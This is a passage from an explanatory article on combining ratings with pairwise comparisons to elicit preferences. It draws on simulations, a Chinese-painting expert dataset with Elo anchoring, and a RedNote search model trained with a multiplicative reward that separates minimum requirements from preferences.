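A positive r favours b, and a positive t is a favourable rating. The function g describes how a user's ratings would be distributed for an output exactly at the threshold, and f describes how their comparisons would be distributed for two equally good outputs. If r can only be 1 or −1, and f gives them equal weight, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with utility measured in a different unit.

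Suppose we code a five-point rating as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and g gives each point the same weight. An output 4 units above the threshold gets the top rating 86% of the time, and one 6 units above it does so 95% of the time. A few ratings will barely distinguish the two outputs, but in a direct comparison the better one wins 98% of the time. Ratings are less informative at the top of the scale because they measure every output against the same distant reference point, whereas a comparison measures the best outputs against each other.

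Fageot and colleagues prove that the estimates are monotone. If a user raises one output's rating and nothing else changes, its estimated lead over the threshold cannot fall. Likewise, if a user changes one comparison in b's favour, b's estimated lead over c cannot fall.

Adding a new judgment differs from changing an old one, because a new rating raises the estimate only if it is higher than the model predicted. In the five-point example, an output 2 units above the threshold should average about 4.5 out of 5, so a new rating of 4 lowers its estimated lead. When answers have a limited range, one judgment can provably shift the estimates by only a bounded amount, which limits the damage from a careless or dishonest answer.

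### When mixing wins in simulation

The simulations used 100 items and a fixed budget of effort for ratings, comparisons or both. All the users were simulated, and they answered according to the model's formulas except where the team deliberately introduced a mismatch.

In the first test, the items' scores followed a normal distribution, the system chose its questions at random, and a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating. Mixing the two gained nothing, since ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mixture recovered the scores about equally well at every budget, with comparisons very slightly ahead.

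The team then changed several conditions:

- A few items were far better than the rest, because the scores came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces many more extreme values than a normal one.
- The accuracy measure gave the best items much more weight.
- Ratings came first, and the system used them to concentrate the comparisons on items that looked good.
- A comparison cost as much as three or eight ratings.

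Under these conditions, a mixture was consistently best. The gain was largest when the items also fell into five known groups and a comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings. At the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either signal alone to over 0.9 with both. The exact mixture hardly mattered, as long as each signal got at least 10% of the budget.

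Spending half of that 100,000-unit budget on ratings means rating each item 500 times, but the researchers consider it unrealistic to collect even several independent ratings of one item from the same user. Mixing also performed best at budgets as small as 500 units, though the gains were smaller. The accuracy measure gives an item 22,000 times as much weight as one whose true score is 10 lower, so a correlation of 0.9 reflects how well the system scored a few top items, not the whole list.

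Part of the gain could come from choosing the comparisons well, since a system that spent its whole budget on comparisons had no earlier estimates to guide it and chose its pairs at random. The team checked this by using comparisons in both stages. Starting with ratings still gave the best result, with about half the budget going to each signal. Ratings seem to be a good way to find the outputs worth comparing, at least for simulated users who need three times as much effort for a comparison as for a rating. The photo and image-quality experiments showed that comparisons by real people are sometimes quicker than ratings.

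### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Evidence from real people comes from PPAINT, Zhao and colleagues' dataset of Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts from fine-arts academies judged 150 paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings for each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). They judged brush technique, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. Each expert first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that illustrated the levels. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings and could declare ties. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

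The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But for each quality, each expert rated a painting only once and compared it about 24 times.

To control for the unequal numbers, the team converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, counting a 4 against a 3 as a win, and measured agreement on each pair. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when the choices were inferred from their ratings. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The difference in numbers therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of comparisons. Practice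 may explain part of it, because the experts always rated the paintings first and knew them by the time they compared them.

The comparisons also took about 108 hours of the experts' time, while the ratings took 7. One expert's comparisons, which took about 7 hours, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took about 1.4 hours in total, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. This favors the ratings, since three experts make up more of the panel than one does. Even so, a project with little expert time might do better to collect more ratings than to add comparisons on this scale.

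### What the anchors changed

Zhao and colleagues then combined the two signals. For each category and quality, they picked up to six anchors, two each at levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing the paintings whose ratings varied least between experts. They ran Elo updates over all the comparisons 150 times. After each pass, the software moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards the position that its ratings implied, so an anchor that had drifted 100 points too high came down by 15. An S-shaped curve then converted each Elo score, q, to the rating scale:

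score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(aq + b)))

Unlike a straight line, this curve always gives a score from 1 to 5. The team fitted a and b to the anchors from all 15 combinations at once.

As a check, they repeated the work with Davidson's model of ties, adding a penalty for anchors whose scores differed from their ratings. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without. The order of the paintings barely depended on the anchors, since the rank correlation between the methods was above 0.99 with or without them. As the principle predicts, a handful of ratings affected the scale, while the comparisons determined the order.

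The size of the improvement is less certain. Both methods pull the same paintings towards the same ratings, so some agreement is built in, and agreement doesn't show that either score is right. The researchers also used agreement between the methods to compare several spacings of the anchor levels. With the widest spacing and a separate curve for each combination, the difference was 0.241, not much better than with no anchors.

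The number of anchors matters too. In a related test, the team trained a vision-language model on scores derived from its own comparisons of paintings. Cutting the anchors from ten to five left the model's rank correlation with the experts' combined scores at 0.70, but its linear correlation, which also depends on the spacing between scores, fell from 0.70 to 0.57. Using 15 anchors instead of ten made little difference.

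### Rate first, then compare

For a person choosing among many outputs, these results suggest a protocol in two stages, with a few extra ratings at the end:

1. Rate each output against the minimum requirements, such as whether a summary gets the facts right, with a separate option for "I can't judge".
2. Drop the outputs that fail, and compare or rank the rest.
3. Rate the best and the worst survivor from 0 to 100, to anchor the utilities.

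Suppose the system has produced 12 summaries and five meet the requirements. The user gives 12 quick ratings, compares every pair of the five acceptable summaries (ten comparisons), and adds two anchor ratings, for a total of 24 judgments. Comparing every pair of the original 12 would take 66, although a system that chose its pairs well could sort them in about 30. The first 12 ratings also show when every summary is unacceptable, which comparisons alone cannot do, and they screen out summaries with factual errors that a user might otherwise prefer for their lively style.

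A strict cut-off will discard good outputs by mistake. If the error in a rating has a standard deviation of 10 points and the cut-off is 50, a summary with a true score of 60 fails 16% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 40 reduces that to 2% but leaves more comparisons to make later. If nearly every output passes, the first stage is hardly worth running.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to training. It describes a language model that answers search queries on the Chinese social platform RedNote, and fixed rules and AI judges score its answers. The judges of minimum requirements, such as factual accuracy, had to match experts' verdicts on single answers. For most other qualities, such as usefulness and brevity, the team tested whether the judges preferred the same answer in a pair as the experts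 did.

The reward multiplies the two parts instead of adding them:

reward = B × U

U is a weighted average of scores for the other qualities. B is a geometric mean of the m scores for minimum requirements, s₁ to s_m, with a small constant δ that keeps it above zero:

B = [ (s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

All the scores run from 0 to 1, and the team set δ to 0.01. An answer that fails one of three requirements completely and passes the others keeps 21% of its reward. With nine requirements, it keeps 60%, so a very appealing answer with a serious fault could still beat a plain one with no faults. A designer who cannot accept such faults should reject any answer that has one, as in the protocol above.

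Multiplying worked better than a weighted sum on most measures, as scored by the reward system itself. Avoidance of made-up claims rose from 0.971 to 0.984 and handling of evidence from 0.586 to 0.709, while basic answer quality fell from 0.991 to 0.988. In a live test on RedNote, users repeated their searches 2.8% less often than with the previous model. The previous model had not gone through this reinforcement learning, so the live result supports the training method as a whole but cannot show how much separating requirements from preferences contributed.
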